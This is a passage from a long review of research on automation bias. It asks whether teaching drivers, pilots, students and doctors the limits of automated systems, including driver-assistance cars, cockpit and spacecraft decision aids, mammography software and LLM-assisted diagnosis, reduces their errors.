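Huang may have been such a driver on 19 March. He wrote that Autopilot had nearly hit the median "again", so he already knew about the fault, and that morning he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. He may have been holding the wheel because he expected the veer, or by chance. The NTSB retrieved the record of that morning only because he died four days later.

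The severity of a crash also affects what gets recorded. The barrier Huang hit had a crash cushion, but an earlier collision had crushed it and nobody had repaired it. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. If he had survived, the crash might have led to little more than an insurance claim. Publicity also affects which crashes become known, because editors are more interested in an essay by a former head of a self-driving division about crashing his own car than in one by a driver who knew nothing about the subject.

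To estimate the effect of knowledge from crashes, researchers would also need to know how common the knowledge is among drivers who do not crash. If all the drivers use the system equally, then:

relative risk = (crashes of drivers who knew ÷ crashes of drivers who did not) ÷ (drivers who knew ÷ drivers who did not)

A value below 1 means that drivers who knew about the fault crashed less often. Suppose investigators examine 14 crashes at places where a system is known to fail, and find that four of the drivers knew about the fault. The table shows what this would imply for three populations of drivers. All the figures are invented.

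| Share of all drivers who knew | Crashes of drivers who knew | Crashes of drivers who did not | Relative risk for those who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 29% | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 4 | 10 | 3.6 |

The same four crashes could have occurred whether knowing a system's limits prevents most crashes, has no effect or is associated with much greater danger. The last is possible because enthusiasts who watch videos about a system probably know more about its faults, but may also use it more, in harder places and with more confidence. Someone who knows exactly how rarely it fails may also decide that watching is not worth the effort. An investigator cannot tell which possibility is true from the four case files alone.

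After the Williston crash, NTSB listed exposure data, meaning how much people use these systems, among its safety issues. It recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles cars travel with the automation on. In 2020, NTSB repeated the recommendation and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Researchers could use these reports to calculate a crash rate, but not to compare drivers who knew a system's limits with those who did not.

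To learn whether knowing a system's limits prevents lapses of attention, researchers would have to test what owners know about particular limits and then follow all of them, including those who never crash. Differences between enthusiasts and other owners would still make the result hard to interpret. A manufacturer could address this by sending a message about a specific weakness to half of a group of owners, chosen at random. Tesla could do this, since it already updates its cars over the air.

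Measuring the result by counting crashes would be slow. Suppose that drivers have one serious crash per million miles with the system on, and that the message cuts this by 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a trial would need to be large enough that about 150 crashes were expected among the owners who did not get the message. If each owner drives 5,000 miles a year with the system on, that means about 30,000 owners in each group for a year. A large manufacturer could run a trial of this size, but a university could not.

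Moments when the system fails and the driver has to correct it would be much more informative. If 70% of uninformed drivers and 80% of informed ones corrected a veer within two seconds, about 300 veers in each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided that most came from different drivers. Researchers would have to count missed veers as well as corrected ones. A count of corrections alone would be misleading, because an informed driver might switch the system off before the dangerous place and have nothing to correct.

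The same records could also show whether drivers who have met a fault change their behaviour where it occurs. If they hold the wheel and watch the road more as they approach that spot, but not elsewhere on the route, they are probably using what they know. Huang's car recorded when it detected his hands but not where it was, so investigators would have had to infer its location for every morning. With location data, they could have checked whether he usually took hold of the wheel before the interchange, and whether 23 March was an exception.

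## Experiments that teach drivers a system's limits

Experiments can separate the effect of knowing a system's limits from other differences between drivers, because researchers randomly choose who gets a lesson. But they are less realistic than everyday driving, since most measure what people do at a desk or in a simulator within an hour or two of the lesson.

Researchers have measured what drivers know after a lesson, how much they trust the system, where they look and whether they take over in time, which are roughly the steps from knowing a limit to acting on it. Some lessons have raised quiz scores without changing any of the later measures, and at least one changed where drivers looked without raising their scores.

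### What drivers know after a lesson

In a 2008 survey cited by DeGuzman (2023) in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 72% of drivers did not know the limitations of the adaptive cruise control in their own cars. DeGuzman's own survey, in 2020 and early 2021, compared 102 owners of cars that had adaptive cruise control or lane keeping with 262 people who had never used either. Owners did not seem to understand the limitations any better than non-owners, and both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them.

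Lessons do improve drivers' knowledge of a system's limits. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation, with 60 people in each. In the experiment on content, everyone watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and a partial automation system modelled on Hyundai's. The video covered the controls and the conditions in which each function may not work, such as bad weather, poor light and faded lane lines. Twenty people saw only this material, and 20 also learned about drivers' own failings. The other 20 took a quiz before the video, received the right answers and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

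Every version raised scores, and the one with feedback raised them most. That advantage is less impressive because the quiz repeated the same questions after the video, and the feedback group had already heard the answers. In the experiment on methods, people who learned in a real car gained more knowledge than those who learned from a video. Driving the car themselves on a closed course taught them no more than watching a demonstration in the car.

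Drivers' knowledge of a system's limits also fades. DeGuzman cites an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) in which drivers forgot limitations they did not encounter. In ordinary use, drivers therefore tend to forget warnings about rare failures, which they have no other way of learning about.

Drivers learn something about a system's limits by using it, though less than training can teach them. In research by Carney and colleagues (2022), which DeGuzman also describes, people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control became more confident about its limitations over six months, but their knowledge scores rose only slightly. They scored better than untrained people who had never used the system and worse than inexperienced people trained with material based on an owner's manual. All three groups then drove a simulator in which they sometimes had to take over speed control.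 The groups with higher scores took over faster, with the trained group first, the owners second and the untrained group last.

### Trust and intentions

The tone of a lesson can affect trust as much as its facts do. DeGuzman reviews two experiments that varied the tone. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave some drivers an introduction that played down the system's limitations and made takeovers seem unlikely. Compared with drivers whose introduction stressed the limitations, these drivers trusted the system more, looked more at another task, and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle appeared. Singer and Jenness (2020) told everyone about the limitations but called the system "AutonoDrive" for some people and "DriveAssist" for others, and varied the emphasis to match. The AutonoDrive group expected the system to handle more and spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

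In both experiments, what people heard beforehand changed what they did at the wheel. But both compared a lesson that stressed the system's limits with one that presented the system favorably, so they don't show whether the first lesson made drivers more careful than they would have been with no lesson or the second made them less careful.

DeGuzman's survey suggested that knowledge affects trust mainly before people have used a system. Among non-owners, those who better understood the limitations of adaptive cruise control trusted it less, and those who trusted the systems less were less inclined to do other things while using them. Among owners, the link between knowledge and trust was not statistically significant, and DeGuzman concluded that teaching specific limits may do little for experienced users. But the survey included only 94 owners of adaptive cruise control, and the estimated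 effect for them was more than half as large as for non-owners (−0.89 against −1.58, with a standard error of 0.62), so the effect could be equally strong in both groups.

Another approach is to teach drivers their responsibilities instead of the system's limits. DeGuzman developed this approach, which she calls responsibility-focused training, with her supervisor, Birsen Donmez. They made two videos, each about eight minutes long. The limitation video listed 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping may not, with a still picture for each. The responsibility video showed only two failures. In one, a slower vehicle cut in while the driver was looking at a phone, and the car crashed. The video then replayed the scene with the driver watching the road and braking in time.

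In an online experiment, 62 people saw one video or the other. Before and after the video, and again four to nine weeks later, they watched the same 16 dashcam clips and described what they would do if they were using the systems. The driver would need to take over in half the clips.

People who had never used the systems became better at telling in which clips they would need to act, whichever video they had seen, and they were still better weeks later. Experienced users did not improve. Every group watched a video, so the newcomers may have learned partly from seeing the clips repeatedly. But experienced users saw the clips just as often, and nobody received the right answers.

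Immediately after the videos, the limitation group was more ready to take over than the other group, whether or not the clip called for it (a difference in response criterion). This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The limitation group also trusted the systems less in clips where they should work, but the video may not be the cause, because this comparison averages all three sessions, including the one before anyone had seen a video.

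A list of limitations may also discourage people from using a system. Among newcomers who saw the limitation video, 44% were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with 13% in each of the other groups, although the differences were not statistically significant. DeGuzman treats lost interest as a drawback, but a driver who decides not to use a system has no automation to supervise.

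Nine of the 62 people drew the wrong lesson from the videos and said they would do more unrelated things while using the systems. A few of them thought the car would stay in its lane while they sent a text. The list of limitations gave two newcomers a reason to relax where the system should work. They said they would feel more comfortable doing other things there, and one called such situations a "green light, metaphorically".

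### Where drivers look

People's stated intentions are weak evidence about where they look, so DeGuzman tested revised versions of the videos in a driving simulator. Thirteen people saw the limitation video, 13 saw the responsibility video and 14 saw neither. All 40 drove with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, plus driver monitoring that showed a red symbol after three seconds of looking away and beeped after four. A search task on a tablet gave them a reason to look away, and they believed part of their pay depended on their driving and on how well they did the task.

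Another vehicle braked or cut in ahead of the drivers eight times. In four of these events the car could slow down enough by itself, and in the other four it would crash unless the driver acted. Clues preceded each event, such as a car closing on a slow lorry in the next lane. The table compares the responsibility group with the other two groups. A long look lasts three seconds or more.

| Measure | Against no video | Against the limitation video |
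|---|---|---|
| Long looks at the tablet before any clue | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Long looks at the tablet once clues were visible | 84% fewer per minute | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the clues | No significant difference | Higher |
| When drivers took over, if they did | Earlier | Earlier |
| Whether drivers took over | No significant difference | No significant difference |
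| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Score on a quiz about limitations | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Compared with no video, the limitation video did not significantly improve where people looked or how they took over. The responsibility group's glances changed, although its members knew no more about the system than the other groups did. Before any clue appeared, they spent about the same share of their time on the tablet as the other groups, so they seem to have looked away just as much but for shorter periods. The Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' field study did much the same in response to reminders. Shorter glances away from the road are safer, but the responsibility group's smallest gaps to the vehicle ahead were no larger.

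The responsibility video's advantage is uncertain. The type of video had a significant overall effect on 4 of the 21 measures of looking and driving, and chance alone would produce about one. The videos differed in presentation as well as content. One used still pictures and the other used acted scenes with collisions, and DeGuzman accepts that people may have paid more attention to the livelier one.

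The contrast is clearest in the cut-in events because both videos had mentioned them. The responsibility group was much more likely than the untrained group to prepare for a cut-in before it happened, for example by moving a foot towards the brake. The limitation group, whose video included cut-ins in a long list of limitations, gained no significant advantage. Showing drivers one failure and its consequences may prepare them better than naming it among dozens of others.

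In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues (2018), some drivers crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle and had taken a classroom lesson on the system's limitations. DeGuzman reports that some drivers in these experiments received alerts when they looked away for too long and an instruction to watch the road as they would when driving by hand. These drivers looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and for more than four, less often than drivers who received neither the alerts nor the instruction.

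In interviews afterwards, many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted or expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The instruction and alerts had improved where drivers looked, but the classroom lesson had not removed that expectation. The car had driven well until then, which may have persuaded them more than the lesson did.

### Whether drivers take over in time

The clearest evidence that knowledge changes how drivers act concerns single, specific limits. In a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015), which DeGuzman summarises, drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they encountered one. Already knowing a limit differs from having just been taught it, though, and people who already know such limits may be more careful drivers.

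Explaining how the system works seems to help less. In a study by Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019), drivers who were given information about a partially automated car were no better at deciding when they would need to take over than drivers who were given none. DeGuzman says the information explained the sensors and their ranges, but Zhang and colleagues say it came from owners' manuals. If it was about sensors, the drivers had to work out from a radar's range whether the car would cope with a scene that was already changing. Boelhouwer and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of remembering and applying such information while driving.

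Zhang and colleagues tested whether drivers could use what they had learned to decide when to switch the function off. After the lessons, participants in the content experiment drove nine simulated scenarios of up to two minutes each, including fog, a dark tunnel and faded lane lines. They were told to switch the function off when they thought it had reached its limits. Quiz scores had risen in both of the foundation's experiments, but neither provided evidence that any type of training significantly improved these decisions. Some lessons produced faster responses or steadier steering in some comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

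This is the clearest case of knowledge failing to change behaviour, but it does not show that lessons are useless. The experiments compared richer lessons with plainer ones and had no untrained group. With 20 people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

The content experiment also scored decisions in a way that fits supervision poorly. The researchers had programmed every function to keep working in the scenarios meant to represent its limits. A driver who left lane keeping on in fog and watched the road closely came to no harm and was arguably doing what Level 2 requires, but the experiment counted leaving it on as the wrong decision.

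### Practising the takeover

Drivers who notice a failure do not always have time to correct it. Raffi Krikorian took the wheel of his Tesla, but it still hit a wall. Practice might make the correction faster or smoother. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* with 48 newly licensed drivers aged 18 to 30 who were new to driver assistance. The simulated car was at Level 3, so the drivers did not have to watch the road and could expect a spoken request to take over.

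Sixteen people learned only how to use the system. Another 16 also learned about its limitations, crashes involving automation, the effects of mental distraction and their legal responsibility. The remaining 16 learned all of this and then practised taking over. An instructor taught them to stop whatever else they were doing, scan the road and mirrors, take control and choose a manoeuvre. They repeated the takeover four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt. In the test, everyone did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen until the car warned them of roadworks or fog six or ten seconds ahead.

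Both groups with the fuller lesson took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the basic group. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 27 metres in that time. Practice did not make people faster than the fuller lesson alone, but the practice group looked more at the mirrors and roadside than either other group and found the takeover less demanding. On average, they also kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the basic group.

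Because the car announced every takeover, these results cannot show whether practice helps a Level 2 driver notice a failure that comes without warning. The measurements from before the announcements are more relevant. Compared with the basic group, drivers given the fuller lesson spent 11 percentage points more of their time looking at the road ahead, and those who also practiced spent 13 points more. Trust in the system did not differ between the groups, so lower trust does not explain why they watched more.

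The effect of practice also depended on which side task the drivers were doing. During the arithmetic, which they could pause, the practice group scanned a wider area than the others. Drivers could not control the pace of the memory task, and all three groups scanned equally narrowly while doing it. A lesson about attention may therefore help least when drivers cannot set the pace of what they are doing, as in a phone call or an online game.

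The experiment favoured the trained groups in some ways. The instructor knew which group each driver was in, and the test came straight after a lesson on the same kind of takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how long the gains last.

### Teaching drivers about their own attention

Stephen Casner, who ran the study of Boeing 747 pilots, and Edwin Hutchins drew on aviation in 2019 to make the most ambitious case for education. DeGuzman used their recommendations as a starting point for her videos. They argue that cars are repeating what airliners went through from the 1980s. Automation prevented some familiar crashes but led to new ones, in which crews misunderstood what it was doing or relied on a warning that never came.

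Airlines at first added pages to the manuals, but crews could not absorb them all. They then began teaching pilots how the automation behaves, how their attention drifts when they use it, and how automation had changed their job. Casner and Hutchins point out that the crash rate barely changed while advanced autopilots spread to about half the US fleet between 1983 and 1996, and that it fell only around the time airlines adopted this teaching.

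Two trends that coincide in one industry are modest evidence that one caused the other. Airlines also choose their pilots carefully and train them on the job beside more experienced colleagues, while most drivers learn alone from whatever the dealer tells them. Casner and Hutchins accept these differences but do not think they justify teaching drivers nothing.

They propose 26 things that a driver should know at a minimum. Eleven concern the automation, including the fact that even its designers do not know every situation in which it will fail. Five concern the driving task, such as the driver's responsibility for whatever happens. The other ten concern the driver. They include the facts that vigilance drops within 15 to 20 minutes, that drowsiness becomes more of a problem once the car has control, and that people overestimate their ability to take over in an emergency.

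Knowing how automation affects drivers has an advantage over knowing the system's limits, because drivers can use that knowledge before their attention fails. A driver who knows that lane keeping works poorly in fog has to remember this as the fog closes in, whereas one who knows that automation makes drowsiness worse can decide before setting off to drive by hand when tired. Casner and Hutchins recommend making such decisions before getting into the car. This is probably the strongest argument for education, because the decision does not depend on a drowsy person remembering a lesson.

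There is also evidence against the idea that this knowledge prevents lapses. Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has not worked well in the past. The 747 pilots Casner studied often missed callouts, although aviation had done more than any other industry to teach people about these limits. Few surveyed users of partial automation said they switched it off when sleepy.

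Two of the experiments partly tested this kind of teaching. One group in Zhang and colleagues' content experiment learned about overtrust, reduced awareness and the mistaken belief that it is safe to use a phone while the system is on. They were not significantly better at deciding when to switch a function off than people who had only the basic lesson. But the researchers measured knowledge, decisions, driving and opinions, not where people looked. The test also lasted about 20 minutes, in pieces of two minutes or less, so attention had little time to fade and the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from teaching people about fading attention.

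The fuller lesson in Wang and colleagues' experiment also explained mental distraction, using the 1987 crash of an airliner whose crew had been interrupted in their tasks. People who received this lesson looked at the road more and took over sooner, but we can't tell which part helped because the lesson also covered the system's limitations and legal responsibility.

A fair test would teach one group of drivers only about their own attention, then have everyone drive for an hour or two, free to switch the automation off or take a break. Researchers would record whether the taught drivers did either before they became drowsy, and whether they caught a failure late in the drive.

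### Small groups, expected failures and short follow-up

A finding that a lesson had no effect is hard to trust when the groups are small. DeGuzman's simulator study had 13 people in each group, so a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would still be a worthwhile improvement on the road, takes about 63 people in each group. The limitation video may therefore have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

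Drivers in these experiments also had good reason to expect trouble. In DeGuzman's simulator, an event occurred about every three minutes, and every driver had already met two sudden braking events in a practice drive. Wang and colleagues told their drivers in advance about the kinds of takeover they might face. At the start of every scenario, Zhang and colleagues reminded theirs to use each function appropriately. Training that works under these conditions may work only when drivers expect trouble.

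Small errors are common on real roads too. Zhang and colleagues cite road tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which five Level 2 systems made an error, such as drifting out of the lane, about once every eight miles. Drivers who see these errors often could stay alert to lane keeping but learn nothing about how the system responds to a stopped car ahead, a situation they may never meet.

Drivers in a simulator are also in no physical danger from a crash. In DeGuzman's simulator, a crash had no sound or jolt, and the two vehicles just overlapped on the screen. People may look away for longer when they can't be hurt, or for less time because researchers are recording their eyes, so a simulator study could overstate or understate inattention on the road. Both effects should apply to every group, which makes the differences between lessons more reliable than the amount of inattention in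 any one group.

The most serious weakness is the lack of follow-up. Only DeGuzman's online experiment tested people again weeks later, and it recorded only what they said they would do. Among the Volvo drivers whose training had stressed the system's limitations, early caution faded within weeks. If the simulator lessons wear off as quickly, drivers will need to repeat them. DeGuzman suggests regular reminders for this reason, but none of the three research teams tested repeated lessons.

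## Experiments that teach people to check a decision aid

Some automated systems only give advice. A cockpit computer displays a fire warning, or a program marks a suspicious area on an X-ray, and the pilot or radiologist decides what to do. Supervising such a decision aid should be easier than supervising an automated car, because the advice arrives at a definite moment and the person can compare it with other evidence. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people make that comparison, and whether teaching them about the aid's mistakes makes them do it more often.

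### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. In one case, the computer displayed an engine-fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots later said that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. Some also remembered a second sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

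Acting on weak evidence can be sensible when the alternative is leaving a burning engine running, but the pilots had stated a stricter standard and had just heard a reminder of what else to look for. They knew the rule but did not apply it when the message appeared, and the false memories suggest that some of them believed they had applied it.

### Errors that an aid introduces

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the aid fails to announce a problem and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

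In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students and a simple flight simulation. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

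Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid's users also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

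When questioned afterwards, 37 of the 40 students who had used the aid remembered that it was not perfectly reliable. On average they thought it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its reliability.

Students who estimated that the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Skitka's text describes this as higher perceived reliability going with fewer errors, but the measure was the estimated share of failures, so higher perceived reliability tended to go with more errors. Wary people may check more, or people who caught more of the aid's mistakes may simply have had more of them to remember.

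Overall, the aid's users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without one, because it helped with the events that it announced correctly. An aid can therefore improve people's average performance while making them much worse at the cases it gets wrong, and anyone who judges it by overall results will not see the second effect.

Experienced people show the same pattern. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots whose aircraft met icing in flight. Compared with having no aid, an aid that identified the kind of icing led to more correct decisions when it was right and fewer when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the wrong advice. The aid's errors did more harm when it also recommended what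 to do.

### Briefings, orders and prompts

Skitka then tried to train people to avoid these errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. All of them heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second heard that they must. A third group also heard that they must check, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction the aid gave.

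Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those given the full briefing followed 2.59. The full briefing cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group, but the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Skitka reports that the briefing also did significantly better than the plain order to check, but the published figures make this doubtful. If each version went to 32 crews, the briefing's advantage over the ordinary instructions is about three standard errors, which is fairly secure, but its advantage over the order is only about one and a half, which chance could easily produce. The briefing also included the order, so part of its benefit may have come from that.

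Students made about as many omission errors whichever instructions they heard and whether or not they saw the prompt, missing about 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Working with a partner did not change omission or commission errors. The journal account, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same result for training, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A plausible reason for this split is that a wrong instruction prompts the person to check, which gives someone who has learned about commission errors an occasion to remember the lesson. When the aid misses something, nothing on the screen prompts them, so they have to remember to check on their own. A driver is in the same position when the car fails to detect a stopped lorry and gives no warning.

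The "Verify" prompt had no effect even though it appeared at the right moment. It came with every instruction, and most instructions were correct, so students probably learned that it didn't indicate whether a particular instruction was wrong. It also gave no reason for checking, whereas the briefing at least described a mistake people make and how to avoid it.

In a companion study published in 2001, Skitka and Mosier's group gave similar training and prompts to airline crews, but neither reduced the crews' errors. A short briefing probably changes pilots' habits less than students', because pilots have spent years learning how to handle cockpit warnings, while the students had first seen the task an hour earlier.

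### Having to answer for the result

Researchers have also tried making people accountable, which gives them a reason to check the aid but no new information about it. In the study with the false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable, with no significant effect on performance. When they reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance had double-checked the automation more often. This correlation was found after the event, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

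Imposed accountability did work with students in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-related errors than those who did not. The pilots may have responded differently because they already answer for every flight, so an experimenter's announcement adds little, whereas a student earning course credit has almost nothing at stake until someone asks for an explanation.

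Similarly, scores and payoffs kept up people's detection in vigilance tasks better than urging did. Accountability makes looking more worthwhile at all times, even when the aid is silent, whereas a lesson about commission errors is useful mainly when the aid has just produced something to check.

### Meeting the aid's mistakes

A research group in Berlin tested whether people check a decision aid more carefully after seeing it make mistakes. The group used a simulated spacecraft whose automated life-support system occasionally broke down. An alarm then came on, and the aid offered a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor, which participants could accept or check first.

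The simulation hid the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs until the person clicked on them, and each click showed a reading for ten seconds. The researchers therefore had a record of which readings each person had checked before accepting a diagnosis. They also knew which readings were necessary, because each fault had its own symptoms. Confirming a diagnosis usually took two to four readings.

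Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task with 24 people. Some only heard that the aid could make mistakes, while others also encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked significantly more of the evidence, but still not everything needed to fully verify a diagnosis. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about a fifth of all participants followed it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested the idea again with 88 engineering students and looked at how long the effect lasted. The students first spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand, and only those who passed a test continued. The researchers told everyone that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either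 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, and finally a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier mistake by the aid | An earlier mistake by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Everyone had received the warning, so the comparison isolates what one bad experience adds to it. The experience seems to help a good deal, since a twentieth of the people who had it followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with a fifth of those who didn't. But the difference is only seven people, and an exact test gives about a 5% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance.

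Almost all of the difference also comes from the shorter session. After two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced the earlier mistake followed the wrong advice, as did two who had. With groups this small, the errors don't show whether the protection lasted.

The records of what people checked are more encouraging. Over the two-hour session, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap in fully checked diagnoses could be larger, because skipping one reading leaves a diagnosis only partly checked. If every diagnosis needed three readings and students skipped readings at random, the first group would have fully checked about 92% of diagnoses (0.974³) and the other group about 78% (0.92³). In reality, a few people probably did most of the skipping, so the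 difference would be spread less evenly across students.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early mistake and recovered slowly as the aid kept getting things right, but they checked almost everything throughout. So people don't necessarily stop checking as soon as they trust a system again. The experience seems to have made checking a routine that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid, at least for an afternoon.

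Walter Huang had also experienced his car's fault before it killed him, but that did not protect him. Two differences from the students' situation may explain why. The spacecraft aid gave the students an alarm and a diagnosis each time, so they always had an obvious moment to check, while Huang's car gave no sign that it was about to veer. The students' experience also applied to every diagnosis, since any of them might be wrong, whereas Huang could reasonably think the car's fault was limited to one place on one road.

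### Looking at the evidence and missing the error

Checking an aid more does not necessarily mean catching more of its errors. Manzey and colleagues reported an earlier experiment with the same spacecraft, in which 56 engineering students worked by hand or with one of three versions of the aid. Those with the aid learned to open only the readings they needed and kept opening more than 90% of them, yet up to half followed the aid the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis.

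Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped some of the necessary evidence. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

Students who caught the aid's mistake spent much longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, as you would expect from someone who sees a number that doesn't fit. Students who opened the contradictory readings but missed the mistake spent no longer than usual. They had apparently kept clicking through the check that their training required without taking in the results, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

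Reichenbach and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and what it showed. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the information they needed. Four had, but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The last student remembered the contradictory evidence accurately but followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

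By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the mistake failed to recall the readings they had checked. The numbers are small, and people may remember evidence as fitting a decision they have just made. But the timing results from the earlier experiment, which did not depend on memory, suggest the same conclusion.

This result is especially difficult for trainers because the students did what they had learned to do. People can follow the instruction "always cross-check" without paying attention to what they read. Neither experiment tested a procedure that made people write down each reading, or say what they expected it to be before opening it. Such a procedure would take longer but would be harder to carry out absent-mindedly.

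The effort of checking a diagnosis also mattered. To confirm a diagnosis of the most complicated faults, students had to change something in the system and see how it responded, as well as open readings. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they agreed to it were the most likely to skip these steps. They also accepted diagnoses faster, although their aid's diagnoses were no better than those of the other versions.

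### Whether training can prevent the bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Manzey also worked on the spacecraft experiments, so he knew the evidence for training.

These experiments support the conclusion that knowing a system's limits does not prevent lapses only if "prevent" means eliminate. No sizable group stopped making errors altogether, and the professional crews did not improve at all. But briefed students made a third fewer commission errors, and students who had encountered one mistake made fewer still, although that second result rests on few people. Instructions alone were the least effective. An order to check had at best a small effect, and a prompt had none.

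Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give a reason to expect training to have limits. They object to routinely blaming complacency for the errors people make with decision aids, because the natural remedy would be to train people to be more careful, and some of the errors have other causes.

Alberdi and colleagues examined software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Specialists read the X-rays and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests, and the marks are meant only to draw their attention to areas they might have overlooked. Earlier researchers had concluded that the software either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi's group found that it reduced some specialists' errors on some cases and increased other specialists' errors on others, even among those who said they distrusted it.

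They propose several ways this could happen. A reader may search an X-ray less thoroughly, or may treat the lack of a mark as evidence that an area is healthy. For example, a reader might cancel a decision to recall a woman because the software had marked nothing, although the procedure forbade this. A reader may also become less cautious about borderline features, which in signal detection terms is a rise in the reader's criterion. Someone working alone might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious shadow, but with the software might wait to see whether it marks the shadow too.

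Training should be able to deal with a reader who breaks a clear rule, because the reader can recognise the moment of breaking it. Preventing a reader's threshold from drifting is much harder, because the reader judges cases one at a time and may never notice the change. Alberdi and colleagues offer these causes as conjectures, and as plausible examples rather than a complete list.

The software can also do harm even when nobody relies on it. Designing it to catch more cancers usually makes it mark more healthy areas as well. Readers feel they need to explain each mark to themselves, which takes time and attention away from the rest of the X-ray. A reader who has learned to be sceptical of the marks still has to deal with them, and may even spend longer on them.

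### Trained users of language models

The same questions have arisen again with language models, which give advice on almost anything and explain it fluently. In the clearest experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

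Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from a ChatGPT model as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors must have lowered scores by an average of more than 20 points on the other three.

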